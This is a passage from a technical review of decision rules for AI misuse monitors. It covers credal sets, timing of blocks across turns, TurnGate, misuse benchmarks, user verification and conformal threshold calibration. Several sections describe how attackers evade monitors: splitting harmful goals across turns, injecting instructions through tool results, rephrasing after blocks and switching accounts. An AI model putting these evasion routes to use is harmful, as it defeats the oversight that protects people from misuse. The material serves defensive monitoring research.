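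the greatest value, over the credal set, of the average of max(loss − v, 0).

Only the part of a loss above the threshold v counts. Löhr and colleagues use held-out data to set v so that roughly a fraction τ of the losses across all cases are above it. Several of the earlier rules are special cases of this one.

| Tail share τ | Plausibility cutoff | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Expected loss at the best estimate |
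| Below 1 | 1 | Tail average at the best estimate |
| 1 | Below 1 | Gamma-maximin |
| Near 0 | Below 1 | Wald's worst-case rule, over the outcomes that the set allows |
| Any | Near 0 | Wald's worst-case rule, over all outcomes |

Because v is the same for every case, τ refers to the worst cases across the whole service rather than a separate tail for each conversation. The rule still doesn't limit the total loss over a month or a year.

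Together, the two kinds of caution can cause a block that neither would cause alone. Take the user with 1,000 similar past conversations, whose p is between 0.5% and 1.7%, and suppose v is 0.5 across the service.

| Method | Answer | Block | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of 1%, all losses | 1.00 | 1.98 | Answer |
| Best estimate of 1%, losses above 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.49 | Answer |
| Whole range, all losses | 1.70 | 1.99 | Answer |
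| Whole range, losses above 0.5 | 1.69 | 1.49 | Block |

An operator who tests each setting separately could therefore underestimate how many legitimate users the combined rule will block.

Löhr and colleagues use a simulated car to show why the credal set matters. The car has to choose a route based on a fixed set of past observations. A short route crosses three hazardous squares and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. A long route is safe, but the short one has the better expected reward even after counting the crashes. An agent that maximized expected reward always took the short route. An agent that used a tail average with the best estimate also took it when the data contained no crashes, because it estimated the danger as zero. The agent with the credal set never crashed, however few observations it had.

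If the three squares are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about 10% of the time, so ten observations of one square would show no crash about 35% of the time. A monitor is in the same position when users start asking about a new piece of software and nobody has yet reported misuse. If its best estimate of the probability of misuse is zero, even a very small τ has no effect, because the tail contains no harmful outcome.

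In a separate test on tissue images, the full method matched or beat the competing methods on tail loss at every level of image corruption. Its average loss was slightly worse on mildly corrupted images and better on badly corrupted ones. But the experiments cover images and simulated driving, where correct labels and crashes are easy to record. Löhr and colleagues also say that the method's sensitivity to the network's internal representation needs closer study.

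### When should a language model commit to an answer?

Manchingal and colleagues tested interval dominance on language models that answer questions. For each possible answer, they take the lowest and highest probability that their five model versions give it. The system rules out an answer if its highest probability is below another answer's lowest, and returns all the answers that remain. It returns a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. If one answer has a probability between 0.50 and 0.70 and its only rival between 0.30 and 0.50, the system returns both because the ranges touch.

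On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and the test, and those answers were 89% to 98% accurate. It also committed less often when the evidence was bad. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the system based on the model Gemma-2-9B committed on 47.6% of the questions when given the right passage and 3.6% when given the wrong one.

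Averaging with a tuned threshold did nearly as well as the credal rule. Manchingal and colleagues averaged the same five versions and set an uncertainty threshold that gave the same commitment rate on the original passages. The average still answered up to 8% of questions with the wrong passage, more than twice as many as the credal rule on Gemma. An operator would also have to set the average's threshold again for new data.

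Their test on harmful requests has the clearest lesson for a monitor.

| Model | Committed on harmful requests | Committed on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 97.2% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 22.8% |

The committed replies to harmful requests were refusals. Safety training had made all five versions refuse in the same way, so their probabilities agreed. Manchingal and colleagues conclude that neither commitment nor uncertainty can detect harm. A monitor should therefore build its credal set over what the user might do rather than over the model's next words, because the spread in those words mostly reflects how the model was trained to reply.

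They also give a version of the rule that accounts for losses. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −κ and abstaining scores 0, the system answers when its lowest plausible probability of being correct is at least κ / (1 + κ). In the standing example, we can treat blocking as abstaining. Compared with blocking, answering reduces the loss by 2 if the user is legitimate and increases it by 100 if the user is a misuser, so κ is 100/2 = 50. The monitor should then answer only if the lowest plausible probability that the user is legitimate is at least 50/51, or about 98%. With p between 0.2% and 5%, that probability is 95%, so the monitor blocks.

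### Do wide sets penalize unusual users?

The main objection to credal sets is that they can turn a lack of data about someone into a reason to block them. One user in the earlier table resembles 1,000 past users, ten of whom were misusers. Another, perhaps an archivist trying to open a dead author's files, resembles only twenty, none of whom were misusers. Under Gamma-maximin, the monitor answers the first user, whose p is at most 1.7%, and blocks the archivist, whose p could be as high as 9%.

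Blocking can also make the problem permanent. Even if every similar user had a clean record, a monitor using Gamma-maximin would need 94 such records before it started answering. But it learns little from the users it blocks, so the number of records may stay at twenty.

Research on forecasting suggests that rare cases get worse predictions. Luo's model always included the next intent among its five best guesses when the user wanted to find a restaurant, but never when the user wanted to book a train, one of the rarest next steps in the training data. *Intent Speaks Louder* found that supplying requested information, which made up only 1.9% of messages, was also the hardest move for its model to recognize after reading the message. Neither study measured how often a monitor would block users in these rare cases, and booking a train isn't suspicious. But a monitor that based its range on how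 well it could forecast each kind of user would give these users wider ranges.

Using the best estimate instead would help many of these users, but it would also cause errors. Suppose the true rate of misuse among people like the archivist is 0.5%. Twenty conversations would include at least one misuser about 10% of the time, raising the estimate to 5% or more. A monitor that acts on expected harm would then block the whole group. If the true rate were 5%, the twenty conversations would include no misusers 36% of the time, and the monitor would answer everyone when it should block. Attackers may look for such gaps, so an unusual request with no recorded misuse is not always safe.

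The size of the penalty depends on the rule. Minimax regret over the set would need 48 clean conversations instead of 94, and alpha-maxmin with α = 0.25 would need 25. Under maximality, the archivist's case remains undecided, so a question or a human review could settle it unless the operator has made blocking the default.

Ellsberg's urn example, like Gardiner's insurance example, leaves out fairness. Someone who avoids the unknown urn gives up only their own chance of a better bet, whereas the archivist bears the loss from the operator's lack of data.

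Operators can reduce the penalty by collecting data where the range is widest. They could have people review a sample of unusual conversations, including blocked ones, but reviewers may not be able to tell what a blocked user would have done. Answering a small random share of the users who would otherwise be blocked would produce better evidence, but it might help some misusers.

Another remedy is to change which conversations count as similar. If the archivist's request means the same as a common one but uses unfamiliar vocabulary, comparing requests by purpose would add hundreds of relevant cases. In Löhr and colleagues' method, similarity depends on the network's internal representation, so replacing the network could change which legitimate users the monitor blocks. Pooling cases this way assumes that misuse is about as common among unusual users as among the rest, and an operator needs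 data on the unusual users to check that.

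## Should the monitor act now, wait or ask?

The rules so far assume the monitor decides once, but in a conversation it decides again at every turn, usually with more evidence. A branch that ends in theft may need several more replies, and the monitor can withhold any of them. Scoring the whole branch as though the monitor couldn't stop it later therefore overstates the harm of answering now.

Suppose misusing the password answer takes two replies. The current reply explains in general terms how recovery tools work and enables 5 units of harm. The next would give exact steps and enable another 95. A simulator that writes out both replies assigns the branch the full loss of 100. But the monitor will check the conversation again before the second reply is sent. Suppose this check catches 90% of misuse and wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate users.

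Backward induction settles the last decision first and uses the result to value the earlier one. If p is 5% now, a flag at the second turn raises it to about 70%, and no flag lowers it to about 0.5%. The break-even for the second reply is 2/97, or about 2.1%, so the monitor should follow the check in both cases. Answering now then has these expected losses:

- With a misuser, 5 + 0.10 × 95 = 14.5.
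- With a legitimate user, 0.02 × 2 = 0.04.

Blocking now still has a loss of 0 if the conversation would lead to misuse and 2 if it wouldn't. With the later check, the monitor should block when 14.5 × p > 1.96 × (1 − p), which raises the break-even probability from about 2% to about 12%. At p = 5%, blocking has an expected loss of 1.90. Answering has an expected loss of 5.00 if nothing can stop the branch, but only 0.76 with the later check.

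The break-even depends heavily on how good the later check is. Each check in the table wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate users.

| Later check | Loss from answering a misuser now | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2.0% |
| Catches 50% | 52.5 | 3.6% |
| Catches 90% | 14.5 | 11.9% |
| Catches everything | 5 | 28.2% |

A later check doesn't change the worst-case rule's decision in this example. Even with a perfect check, a misuser causes a loss of 5, which is more than 2, so the monitor still blocks everyone.

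### When waiting fails

Waiting gains almost nothing if the current reply would do most of the harm. If it would cause 95 units of harm and the next only 5, answering a misuser now has an expected loss of 95.5, and the break-even falls back to 2%. The same is true of an agent's irreversible actions, such as sending a payment or mailing out a customer list, because a check at the next turn comes too late.

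The later check's 90% catch rate must also hold for misusers who have just got past the present check. Wording that gets past the judge now will probably get past it again in two minutes. If the later check caught only 40% of these misusers, the break-even would be about 3%. A misuser can also take the first answer to a new account, where the later check has no history to use.

Another danger is that the monitor keeps postponing action. If someone splits a harmful goal into twenty replies worth 5 units each, the chance to check again at the next turn can seem to justify allowing each one. Backward induction avoids this only if the operator values the later check by what the monitor will actually do at that turn.

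*THRD* (2026), a defense against attacks spread over several turns, is designed to wait. One of its components judges each reply after it is sent, and the system uses the verdict at the next turn. The reasoning is that a single partly helpful reply rarely completes a harm. This works when the first reply contributes 5% of the harm and the second 95%, but not when the order is reversed.

### Waiting for the reply that completes the harm

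*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a monitor that checks each reply before the user sees it. TurnGate is designed to find the closure turn, the earliest turn at which sending the reply would give a capable person enough information to carry out the harmful goal. It should let replies pass until that turn, then block. It reads the conversation so far and the waiting reply, without simulating branches. It needs the reply because the same questions can be safe if the model answers in generalities and harmful if it supplies the missing details.

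To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues needed conversations with a known closure turn. They had an automated attacker try several questions at each turn, read the answers and back up after refusals, until an evaluator judged that the information was sufficient. They started from 200 harmful and 200 harmless goals in each of two fields, chemistry and cybersecurity, and generated twenty conversations per goal. The resulting dataset, MTID, has 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations, and the harmless ones use similar technical vocabulary. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, first on turn-by-turn labels and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded blocks at the closure turn and penalized early blocks, misses and false alarms.

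| Monitor | Harmless conversations left alone | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked early | Attacks blocked at closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading everything | 82.6% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on whole-conversation labels | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
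| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

Reinforcement learning cut misses by about 20 percentage points, but roughly two thirds of that gain came from blocking attacks early rather than at closure. Whether this matters depends on the loss assigned to an early block. Shen and colleagues treat an early block of an attacker as a partial failure, whereas in the standing example blocking a misuser causes no loss at any turn. Blocking too soon harms legitimate users, and the first column measures that harm. With the standing example's losses and 1% misuse, TurnGate's expected loss per conversation is 0.51, compared with 0.70 before reinforcement learning and 1.00 for never intervening.

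Attackers who adapt do much better against TurnGate. When the automated attacker could change course after each block, it succeeded 26% of the time within one round of five attempts and just under 68% of the time within five rounds. If the later check in the two-reply example missed 68% of misusers and wrongly blocked 16.6% of legitimate users, the break-even would be about 2.3%, so there is little to gain from waiting against an attacker that persistent.

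TurnGate also loses accuracy outside its training subject. It missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks after training only on chemistry, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity.

### Flags that come too early

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures timing with an interval instead of a single turn. The harm window opens when an agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one example, the agent drafts an email to trick people into giving up their passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between messages 25 and 68.

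The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. It covers split-up requests (decomposition attacks) and prompt injection, in which harmful instructions reach the agent through a tool, for example in an email it reads. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations and allowed false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

Most monitors detected decomposition attacks well but located them poorly. With Gemma 4, a monitor that judged the intent behind the whole conversation flagged 95.6% of the attacks, but at best placed its first flag inside the window in 16.6%. The most accurate configuration, which extracted suspicious passages and then scored them, reached 49.5%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. Fixing the thresholds in advance lowered the results by about 12 percentage points on average.

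Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. By this measure, an early warning like RECAST's, which comes a couple of turns ahead, counts as a mistake. There is still too little evidence at that point to justify ending the conversation, but the warning may be a good reason to look more closely.

A second test used transcripts in which the agent refuses a harmful request. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The refusal had already prevented the harm, so this is the same error as scoring a branch that nothing can stop.

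One model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, and language models marked where the harm began in the decomposition attacks. When two models labeled the same 40 transcripts, they chose exactly the same message 67.5% of the time. Small differences in timing are therefore unreliable, but disagreement about the labels is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 95.6% versus 16.6%.

### Rules that abandon their own plans

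A plan to wait is useful only if the monitor carries it out. A monitor that minimizes expected harm with a single value of p will follow its plan if it updates p by Bayes' rule. A monitor that uses gamma-maximin or minimax regret can reverse its earlier plan even when nothing surprising has happened.

Suppose an operator knows that exactly 1% of people who ask about password recovery are misusers. The monitor will ask for a reason, and users give four reasons equally often, but the operator has no idea which ones misusers give. The plan to answer everyone has an expected loss of 1.00 whichever reasons misusers give. Blocking everyone has an expected loss of 1.98, and blocking only some reasons has a greater worst-case loss than answering everyone. Gamma-maximin therefore selects the plan to answer everyone.

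Now a user says it is for coursework. If no misusers give that reason, p is 0. If they all do, p is 1% out of 25%, or 4%.

| When the monitor decides | Greatest expected loss from answering | Greatest expected loss from blocking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hearing the reason | 1.00 | 1.98 | Answer |
| After hearing any of the four reasons | 4.00 | 2.00 | Block |

The monitor blocks no matter how the user answers, and the operator could have predicted this before the monitor asked. Asking the question has nearly doubled the expected loss.

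Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain such reversals as a change of game. The original plan protects against an opponent who chooses the probabilities before the user gives a reason, while the later decision protects against one who chooses them afterwards and can make that reason the one most associated with misuse. If misusers are 1% of all users, they can't be 4% of the users behind every reason, so the first game is the right one. The operator should commit to answering everyone and change the plan only if it learns from new data which reasons misusers give.

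*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) instead changes the credal set, requiring it to be rectangular. A rectangular set contains every combination of a plausible distribution over the next observation and plausible beliefs after each possible observation. In the example, the enlarged set includes a case where p is 4% after all four reasons, and so 4% overall. Gamma-maximin then blocks from the start. The monitor no longer reverses itself, but only because the enlarged set no longer reflects the one thing the operator knew, that misuse is 1% of the total. According to *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026), deciding afresh after each observation amounts to planning with this enlarged set from the beginning.

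Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this problem, using the example of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. People sensibly prefer a bet on "blue or green", which has a known chance of two thirds, to one on "red or green". Making the set rectangular reverses that preference. Epstein and Schneider think rectangular sets are more natural when people form their beliefs one step at a time. An operator could form beliefs this way by estimating a separate range for p after each kind of message.

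Minimax regret has another problem. Its choice depends on which actions are available, so the monitor can abandon its plan when an action expires. In the earlier example with a suspend button, the monitor blocked when it could suspend the account and answered when it couldn't. Suppose it can suspend the account only at the first turn. At that turn it plans to block the next reply, because blocking has a maximum regret of 9 and answering has 10. One turn later, suspension is no longer possible, and the maximum regrets are 2 for blocking and 1 for answering. The monitor therefore answers, although it has learned nothing new about the user.

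*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) proves that this kind of reversal disappears if the regret calculation includes expired options and no new information arrives. In one of the paper's examples, including them also prevents procrastination, where someone keeps planning to start tomorrow. When new information does arrive, preventing reversals also requires the beliefs to meet a condition similar to rectangularity.

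*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) describes another common remedy, which is to predict the reversals and consider only plans that the decision maker will carry out. This changes the earlier calculation about waiting if Gamma-maximin is going to block everyone at the second turn, because the later check then wrongly blocks 100% of legitimate users instead of 2%. In that case, answering now doesn't help them and still lets misusers do 5 units of harm.

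*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* offers a test for rules that minimize the greatest loss or regret. The test is to find the probabilities under which the rule would be the best choice, update them on the evidence, and judge whether a reasonable person would act on the result. If not, the operator should expect to override the rule.

### What the text cannot settle

Waiting helps when later messages will reveal more about the user, but sometimes they won't. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, point out that a judge can't distinguish users with different intents if they send identical text. The best possible estimate of p is then the share of misusers among everyone who sends that text.

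They also asked 95 people whether a model should respond to seven everyday requests, after explaining the risks of both refusing and responding.

| Request | Inclined to respond | Unsure | Inclined to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How scammers obtain personal data, to prevent it | 56.9% | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| Common scams, to see whether parents were victims | 53.7% | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| Gaslighting tactics, to recognize them in someone | 49.5% | 37.9% | 12.6% |
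| How a burglar in the news did it | 47.4% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| How hackers broke into a website in the news | 23.2% | 42.1% | 34.7% |
| How someone made a bomb in a school laboratory | 12.6% | 21.1% | 66.3% |
| Names of pornographic sites, to block them for a child | 9.5% | 17.9% | 72.6% |

More people wanted to refuse the parent than the person asking about the bomb, although the parent's list would do far less harm. The survey is small and measures preferences, so it doesn't show which answers would be safe. But it suggests human reviewers who see only the text will often disagree too.

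### Asking, reviewing and answering in part

A clarifying question helps only if legitimate users and misusers answer it differently. Suppose 95% of legitimate users give a plausible purpose and 80% of misusers invent one. A plausible answer then lowers p only from 1% to 0.84%. Failing to give one raises p to 3.9%, which is above the break-even. But most misusers will give a plausible answer once they know what the monitor accepts.

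*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) describes a system in which a small model writes follow-up questions designed to draw out the user's real purpose, while a filter removes usable details from the main reply. In an early test, the system defended against 98.05% of attacks on GPT-4o, compared with 19.96% for the model's own safeguards. The test set contained no harmless conversations, so a system that refused every request could have scored as well.

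The monitor can allow a partial answer without finding out who the user is. It could let the model explain what password recovery tools do and recommend the software maker's own recovery service, but leave out the steps for opening a file. That would give the student almost all the help they need, and the person locked out of their tax records somewhat less. It may also delay the closure turn, because the conversation would still lack the decisive details. *TRACE* (2026) builds a similar range of responses into a monitor that scores two competing hypotheses about the user's intent, chooses an action and writes a matching reply.

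Human reviewers can apply judgment and knowledge that the monitor lacks, but they are slow and would struggle to keep up with the false alarms on a large service. They also couldn't distinguish between conversations with identical text unless they could check something outside the conversation.

### The price of verified access

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes getting that outside information by verifying users, since an identity document or professional certificate is harder to fake than a claim made in a chat. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories, each requiring a particular kind of proof. An identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, might be enough for moderate risks, while detailed questions about viruses might require a biosafety certificate. Borderline requests could be answered, with closer logging.

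In the running example, suppose verification takes 0.2 units of effort for a legitimate user, and one in ten can't or won't complete it and so loses the full 2. The average loss per legitimate user is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.38. Suppose also that one misuser in ten gets through and causes the full harm, for an average loss of 10 per misuser. The table compares verification with the other choices, using the two-reply example for the later check. Verified users get no later check.

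| p | Block | Answer, no later check | Answer, later check | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 5% | 1.90 | 5.00 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 10.00 | 1.49 | 1.34 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 20.00 | 2.93 | 2.30 |

If the monitor has no later check, verification is the best choice when p is between about 0.4% and 14%. With a later check, that range shrinks to between 7% and 14%, because answering and waiting is better below 7%.

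Verification also helps when p is uncertain. When p could be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%, some criteria allowed both answering and blocking. Verification has a smaller expected loss than blocking at every value in that range, so an operator who can offer it no longer has a reason to block. Gamma-maximin also selects verification, because its greatest expected loss is 0.86, compared with 1.996 for blocking.

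Wybitul argues that verification is a clear improvement if operators offer it only for requests they would otherwise refuse, because legitimate users gain an option and strict requirements can deter nearly all misusers. Verification must stop nearly all misusers to be worthwhile, since at p = 20% it is better than blocking only if fewer than about 6.5% of them get through. Extending verification to requests that the service now answers adds friction, though perhaps not much, as Wybitul estimates that requiring it for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

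The scheme is still a proposal, and proof of identity doesn't show what someone intends. A verified person can still want to open a roommate's file, so for the password question, proof of owning the file would be more useful than a passport. Linking names to sensitive questions also creates a record that someone could leak or use for surveillance. Some legitimate users, such as researchers in countries that don't issue the required certificate, couldn't qualify. Wybitul suggests approving them by hand in the meantime, which would again require human reviewers.

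## How can an operator set and test the rule?

An operator who is torn between several aggregation rules can compare them with a procedure in four steps:

1. State the losses from misuse and from blocking for each class of harm.
2. Choose a limit on the false positive rate.
3. Set each rule's threshold so that it just meets this limit on legitimate conversations.
4. Compare how much misuse the rules catch, and how serious that misuse is.

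### Stating the losses

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating cybersecurity requests on five properties: how much of an attack the reply would carry out, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the reply shows, how far it could improve someone's defenses, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Raters look at the technical content and ignore the user's stated purpose, which is easy to fake. In one example, a user asks a model to search cloud storage for files that contain passwords, download them and erase the logs. Three leading models refused one version of this request and complied with another, although only the opening words differed.

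The ratings can distinguish between requests that look alike. Two of the example requests ask how to make software start automatically, one on a Cisco network device and one on Windows. Both fall in the same category of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attack techniques. The framework rates the Cisco request as medium-risk and quite uncommon among legitimate users, and the Windows request as low-risk and quite common.

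An operator then writes a policy in terms of the ratings. The strictest example allows only requests with a low risk and at least a moderate defensive benefit. Taken literally, it would block the person locked out of their own tax records, because opening that file has no defensive benefit. The loss from blocking should therefore include lost everyday usefulness as well as lost security benefits.

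The ratings are ordered categories, so the operator still has to assign a loss to each one. The break-even formula depends on how common misuse is relative to legitimate use, so a rare request isn't necessarily suspicious. Linder and colleagues suggest that a later version could rate the frequency of illegitimate use too. They leave the choice of aggregation rule to the operator, who may average the estimates or take the worst one if a reply could help with several attacks.

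### A limit or a price

An operator who acts on expected harm must assign a loss to each kind of mistake. The Neyman-Pearson approach instead limits one kind of error and minimizes the other. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) adapts this approach from statistical testing. Here, the operator would limit false positives, and the monitor would catch as much misuse as possible within that limit. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) notes that assigning losses requires someone to know them and gives no explicit control over the false positive rate.

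Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, with an average of 0 for legitimate conversations and 2 for misuse. Limiting the false positive rate to 5% puts the threshold at 1.65, whatever the base rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) shows that a threshold that minimizes total errors changes with the base rate. If misuse becomes twice as common as legitimate use, that threshold falls to 0.65 and the false positive rate rises to 25.7%.

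A fixed limit protects legitimate users from such swings, but it can waste their time. The table applies the standing example's losses to the same two bell curves.

| Base rate | Method | Threshold | False positives | Misuse caught | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Price | 1.34 | 9.0% | 74% | 0.43 |
| 1% | 5% limit | 1.65 | 5.0% | 64% | 0.46 |
| 0.1% | Price | 2.50 | 0.6% | 31% | 0.08 |
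| 0.1% | 5% limit | 1.65 | 5.0% | 64% | 0.14 |

When misuse is 0.1% of conversations, a monitor that never intervened would have an expected loss of 0.10, so the monitor with the 5% limit does more harm than good. Every limit also implies how many times worse one misuser is than one needless block. For the 5% limit, this ratio is about 27 at a base rate of 1% and about 275 at 0.1%. Before adopting a limit, an operator should calculate the ratio and compare it with the ratio of the losses from the first step, which is 50 for the password question. If classes of harm differ greatly in severity, each class needs its own limit.

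### Why the false positive rates must match

Suppose one monitor averages the harm scores of twenty branches and another adds them up. Both rank conversations in the same order, so they are equally good at telling misuse from legitimate use. But if nineteen branches score 0.02 and one scores 0.95, the average is 0.07 and the total is 1.33. If both monitors use a threshold of 0.5, only the one that adds would block this conversation, and in a test at that threshold it would catch far more misuse. If the operator instead set each monitor's threshold to stop 1% of legitimate users, the two would make identical decisions.

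The same problem affects comparisons of rules that really do differ, such as the one between StreamGuard's five versions, which shared one threshold.

Some rules can't meet every limit an operator might choose. In the running example, the worst-case rule applied to losses blocks either everyone or no one, so an operator can tune only the version that compares the highest harm score with a threshold.

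*AERIC* (2026) shows how hard an unmatched comparison is to interpret. Its monitor reads a language model's internal activity as the model writes and forecasts whether the reply is about to turn harmful. The researchers set its threshold to catch as much harmful text as possible while triggering on at most 10% of safe text in a calibration set. They tested it on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, with Qwen3-8B writing the replies. AERIC triggered within the first 64 tokens on 64.4% of the requests, compared with 10.6% for the safety classifier Qwen3Guard-Stream and 21.9% for another, ShieldGemma.

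However, the 10% limit applied only to AERIC, and the other monitors kept their built-in thresholds. If those thresholds trigger on 1% of safe text, much of the gap may come from the difference in thresholds. AERIC's lead was much smaller in a comparison that needs no threshold. On two collections of subtly harmful replies, its AUC was 0.714 and 0.858, against 0.683 and 0.822 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. These collections differ from HarmBench, so the figures don't show how large AERIC's lead on HarmBench would be at equal false positive rates. HarmBench also contains no safe requests, so the test can't show whether AERIC stayed within the 10% limit on new text.

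AUC can't fully replace matching, because it averages over all false positive rates, including many that no operator would accept. The choice of false positive limit also affects how often a monitor triggers early. When the researchers tightened the limit from 10% to 5%, the share of harmful calibration text on which AERIC triggered within sixteen tokens fell from 90% to 77%.

### How many benign conversations does a limit need?

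A threshold that stops no more than 5% of a sample of legitimate conversations may still stop more than 5% of all legitimate conversations. Tong and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that met the limit in each of 1,000 simulated datasets, and about half of those thresholds broke the limit on the wider population. This happens because the threshold is fitted to the sample, which is as likely to understate the share of legitimate conversations stopped as to overstate it.

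Their remedy is to score benign cases that played no part in training, sort the scores, and choose a threshold high enough that the chance of breaking the limit is small. The most cautious choice is the highest benign score. With n benign cases and a limit of r, the chance that this threshold breaks the limit is at most

(1 − r)^n.

For 95% confidence, a 5% limit on the false positive rate requires 59 benign cases, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. The same arithmetic applies to testing a finished monitor, so confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign conversations with no false alarms. If one false alarm occurs, the test needs about 4,700 conversations. A monitor that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true rate is 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 3,000 conversations.

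On a service with 100 misusers per million conversations, RECAST would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%. Confirming that rate would take about 33,000 benign conversations, and people would have to review every alarm in the sample because some may be real misuse.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from held-out examples without assuming that the scores follow any particular curve. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use it to control agents that operate phone apps. Their method works as follows:

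1. Train a model, the Guardian, to score the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 1.
2. Set aside n labeled actions that the training did not use.
3. For each possible threshold, count the harmful actions in this set that score at or below it. CORA would execute these.
4. Add one to the count and divide by n + 1.
5. Choose the highest threshold for which the result is within the limit.

With 999 actions set aside and a limit of 1%, CORA can execute at most nine harmful ones, because (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. The added one covers the case where the next action is harmful and gets executed. The guarantee assumes that the new action and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The new action's expected risk then equals the average over all 1,000 actions, which is at most 1%.

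This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so any one threshold may still break the limit. It therefore needs less data than Tong and colleagues' method. For a 0.1% limit, 999 examples can be enough, whereas their method needs 2,995 to give 95% confidence that the particular threshold meets the limit.

CORA limits the share of all actions that are both harmful and executed. If only 1% of actions are harmful, an agent can execute everything and still meet a 5% limit. To stop 90% of those harmful actions, an operator has to set the limit at 0.1%.

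In Feng and colleagues' main calibration test, the harmful share was 2.42%, below the 5% limit, and the agent executed about 90% of actions without interruption. Another test included the Diagnostician, a second model that decides what to do with actions the Guardian rejects. The harmful share rose to 5.67%, above the limit, and the share executed rose to 93.3%. Both rose by just over three percentage points, so nearly all the extra actions executed seem to have been harmful. An operator should therefore calibrate the whole system, including whatever happens after a block.

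A limit on executed harm also doesn't limit false positives. CORA invoked the Diagnostician on 0.42% of steps in Feng and colleagues' own benign tasks, but it wrongly flagged 53.9% of safe cases on an outside benchmark, MobileRisk.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply the method to false positives instead, so they need only legitimate examples for calibration. For each new case they calculate

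(1 + the number of legitimate examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1),

and intervene if the result is within the limit. They tested this on phishing and spam emails with 2,000 legitimate examples and a 1% limit. When Claude Sonnet 4 scored the emails, a threshold tuned in the ordinary way wrongly flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails and caught 93.8% of the bad ones. The conformal threshold wrongly flagged 0.8% and caught 87.5%.

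The method worked less well when the scores were coarse. GPT-4o used only ten different values, so the threshold could move only in large jumps. The conformal version caught 56.4% of bad emails with a false positive rate of 0.1%, far below the limit. When the researchers made GPT-4o's answers vary, averaging three of them instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and the share of bad emails caught from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the false positive rate stayed near 0.5%.

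The average of twenty coarse scores can take many more values than their maximum, so an operator can choose a threshold on the average that brings the false positive rate closer to the allowed limit. When that limit is strict, averaging may do better partly for this reason. A fair test should therefore report the false positive rate that each rule reached.

### When users adapt or traffic changes

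Exchangeability fails when new conversations differ systematically from those in the calibration set. Bista and colleagues give a bound for changes in legitimate traffic, in which the limit loosens by the size of the shift. If a new kind of question makes up 2% of legitimate conversations and the rest stay the same, a 1% limit could become 3%.

A limit on false positives depends only on legitimate users, so attackers who change their wording reduce the catch rate without breaking the limit. They can break a limit on executed harm, such as CORA's, because it assumes that future harmful actions resemble past ones. Legitimate users also adapt after a false alarm, some by rephrasing their questions and others by leaving, so later traffic differs from the traffic the operator used to set the threshold.

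Feng and colleagues partly correct for changing traffic by giving more weight to calibration examples from apps that have become more common. They don't claim this restores the original guarantee, and the reweighting can't help if people start using the same app in a new way. They also keep all the steps of a run together when dividing their data, because neighboring steps resemble each other. A monitor's operator should likewise count conversations instead of turns.

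Legitimate examples are hard to collect without bias because the users a monitor blocks rarely get a chance to show they were harmless. The operator also has to recalibrate on fresh legitimate conversations after changing the judge, the simulator or N.

### Paired benign sessions and ordinary traffic

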